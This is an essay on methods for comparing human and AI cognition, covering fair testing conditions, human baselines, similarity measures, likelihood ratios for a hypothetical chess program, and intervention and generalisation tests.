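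Sometimes people and networks need different versions of a task. People can recognise an object from a small patch of a picture, but below a critical size their accuracy drops abruptly. When experimenters tested networks on patches chosen to suit people, the networks' accuracy seemed to decline gradually, which looked like a basic difference. When another team used patches chosen to suit networks, the networks' accuracy dropped abruptly too.

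Testing under fair conditions can also confirm that people and networks differ. Nine convolutional networks learned many abstract picture puzzles but stayed at or near chance when judging whether two shapes were the same. Neither the answer options nor sharpness of vision could explain the gap. According to Bowers and colleagues, later networks have succeeded at this task only when the test images resembled the training images.

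Instructions matter as much for language models as for people, but *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) notes that people may get instructions and practice trials while models get neither. A model that fails to answer in the required format may still assign the right answer a higher probability than the wrong one. In chess, people and models need the same goal, a notation they can read and a stated limit on time or search. Their search can't be made equal, so researchers should vary the limit and report how the results change.

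### Match accuracy and compare people with people

Two systems tested under fair conditions may still differ in accuracy, which affects measures such as error consistency. Researchers could adjust a program's search, or the players' time, until both find the best move in 70 per cent of ordinary positions. They should do this with positions outside the test, because the accounts make predictions about accuracy on the test positions. Changing the amount of search may also change the process. One language model used simpler rules when it reasoned less, so researchers should be suspicious of a resemblance that appears at only one setting.

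The human standard must come from people's actual answers, not from an answer key. In *On Benchmarking Human-Like Intelligence in Machines*, Ying, Collins and colleagues (2025) gave 117 people questions from nine benchmarks, most of them about social or moral judgement. On average, people agreed with the official answers 69.7 per cent of the time. On a benchmark about whether remarks were supportive, they agreed 45 per cent of the time, less than the 50 per cent expected from guessing. A model with a perfect score on that benchmark would answer differently from most people. Ying and colleagues recommend comparing a model with the whole spread of human answers, including how unsure people are.

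*CogGym* (2026), a collection of 258 experiments on common-sense reasoning, includes a human-human baseline, which measures how well the answers of one half of the participants predict those of the other half. In text experiments, one half's answers accounted for 93 per cent of the variation in the other half's, while the best of 50 language models accounted for 59 per cent. In video experiments, the figures were 92 and 43 per cent.

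A model can also reproduce an average human effect while making different errors. *CogBattery* (Hou, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested 54 open models on tasks that included the n-back test, in which the participant responds when an item matches the one shown a set number of steps earlier. Models, like people, responded more often to lures, which match an item at the wrong distance, than to control items. But they also responded far more often than people did to ordinary items that called for no response. A study that reported only the difference between lures and controls would not have shown this.

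### Why similarity measures disagree

Researchers who compare internal representations have to choose a measure, and the choice can reverse how systems rank in similarity. In The Transmitter's *Mind over metrics*, the neuroscientist Alex Williams cites a review that found well over 30 measures in use. Some compare geometry. Representational similarity analysis, for instance, calculates the distance between a system's responses to each pair of pictures, then correlates these distances with those in another system. Other measures fit weights to a network's units and test how well the weighted sums predict the responses of neurons.

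Suppose a brain and two networks respond to pictures of a cat, a dog and a car. Network A responds identically to the cat and the dog. Network B contains exact copies of the brain's neurons, plus a unit that responds strongly to bright backgrounds. Only the dog picture has a bright background. The table gives invented distances between each system's responses to the three pictures.

| System | Cat–dog | Cat–car | Dog–car | Correlation with the brain's distances |
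|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brain | 1 | 4 | 4 | – |
| Network A | 0 | 4 | 4 | 1.0 |
| Network B | 10 | 4 | 11 | −0.4 |

A's geometry matches the brain's perfectly, while B's matches it badly. But B predicts the neurons better, because the fitted weights can ignore its brightness unit and reproduce every neuron's responses, whereas A cannot predict any neuron that responds differently to cats and dogs. Predicting from brain to network, as Muzellec and Kar did, would reveal B's extra unit.

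Rankings also depend on the data. Bowers and colleagues describe a network that ranked in Brain-Score's top ten on one set of recordings from an early visual area and outside the top 110 on another set from the same area. Across networks, scores on the two sets correlated at only 0.42.

Williams advises researchers to report several measures rather than rely on a single ranking. The ICLR workshop talk *Confronting the challenges of comparing human and machine cognition* likewise recommends varied techniques that reach similar conclusions. Errors can provide a further check, since Xu, Bikakis and colleagues (2025) found in *Measuring Error Alignment for Decision-Making Systems* that systems with similar representations also tend to give the same wrong answers. But agreement between measures is not decisive, because one confound can affect several of them. In the experiments by Bowers's group,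 for example, pixel patches could raise both geometric and predictive scores. Choosing the measure by what the rival accounts claim is safer. Geometry is relevant if they differ over which objects a system treats as similar, and prediction if they differ over what information it has.

### Forty chess positions

Suppose a chess program is given 40 positions, each with a familiar good move and a better one. On the humanlike account, the program considers the familiar move first, which keeps it from finding the better one, so it should play the familiar move with probability 0.6. On the rival account, the program compares all the candidate moves and misses the better one only when its advantage lies too many moves ahead, so it should play the familiar move with probability 0.3. The program plays the familiar move in 24 of the 40 positions.

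Each familiar move is twice as probable on the humanlike account, 0.6 against 0.3. Each of the other 16 moves is less probable on it, 0.4 against 0.7. The likelihood ratio multiplies these together:

(0.6 / 0.3)²⁴ × (0.4 / 0.7)¹⁶ ≈ 2,170

The data are therefore about 2,200 times more likely under the humanlike account than under the rival one. Someone who initially thought the rival account 100 times more likely should now think the humanlike one about 22 times more likely.

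The strength of the evidence depends largely on which positions are chosen. If the rival account had predicted 0.5, the same 24 familiar moves would favour the humanlike account by only 2.2 to 1.

The calculation also assumes that the positions are independent. Suppose they are really ten groups of four near-copies, and the program always makes the same choice within a group. It has then made ten separate choices, six of them familiar, and the ratio is

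(0.6 / 0.3)⁶ × (0.4 / 0.7)⁴ ≈ 7

A third account may also predict 0.6. On this account, the better move is too hard for the program to find in 60 per cent of the positions, so it plays the familiar move as the best one it can find. The likelihood ratio between this account and the humanlike one is 1, and testing more positions of the same kind would not change it as long as both accounts kept predicting 0.6.

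### Intervene on the supposed process

Removing the familiar solution would distinguish between these two explanations. Researchers could take the 24 positions where the program played the familiar move and alter a piece in each so that this move no longer works but the better one still does. The Einstellung experiments did the same with human experts. If the familiar move was blocking the better one, the program should now find the better one in most of the 24 positions. If the better move was too hard, the program should still miss it in nearly all of them.

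The test needs a control, because a program that chooses partly at random will change some of its moves on a second attempt anyway. Researchers should also alter an irrelevant piece in each position, leaving both solutions intact. If the program solves the positions as people do, it should switch to the better move much more often when the familiar move stops working than after the irrelevant change.

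Research on infants shows how easily researchers can miss a third explanation. *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)* describes a 2007 experiment in which infants watched one puppet help a climber up a hill and another push it down. Most then reached for the helper, apparently because they preferred helpful behaviour. Another team noticed that the climber bounced at the top of the hill, but only in the helping scenes. When the team varied which scenes included bouncing, infants preferred the puppet from the scene with bouncing, and they showed no preference if both scenes had it. The original study's first author disputed this experiment. In 2024, a much larger replication in 37 laboratories found no significant preference for the helper, so it is also worth repeating a result before debating its cause.

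Researchers with access to a network's activations can test the supposed process more directly. They can patch in activations from the altered position on the squares involved in the familiar move. If the better move then becomes much more likely, the original information on those squares was making it less likely. As a control, they should repeat this with activations from the position with the irrelevant change, which should have little effect.

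### Test beyond the training data

A network trained on human games might pass all these tests because it has learned which moves people play in both versions of a position. Researchers therefore need to repeat the tests on tasks where the system has had no human behaviour to imitate. For example, the models that Rmus and colleagues trained on process measures lost their advantage on other tasks.

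One way to test whether an AI solves a task the way people do is to change the rules of a familiar puzzle. GPT-3, an early language model, had reached roughly human accuracy on several kinds of analogy puzzle, such as "If abc changes to abd, what does pqrs change to?" *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines* reports that Martha Lewis and a collaborator then gave people and GPT models similar puzzles with a reordered alphabet, or with symbols in place of letters. People solved them about as well as before, but the models did substantially worse.

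Researchers could invent a small board game and teach it to both people and the chess program. Both would practise on positions that one method always solves, as Luchins's participants did with water jugs, and then face positions where a shorter solution also works. If both kept using the practised method until it stopped working, and then found the shorter solution, the program could not have copied that pattern from records of people playing the game, because a newly invented game would have no such records.
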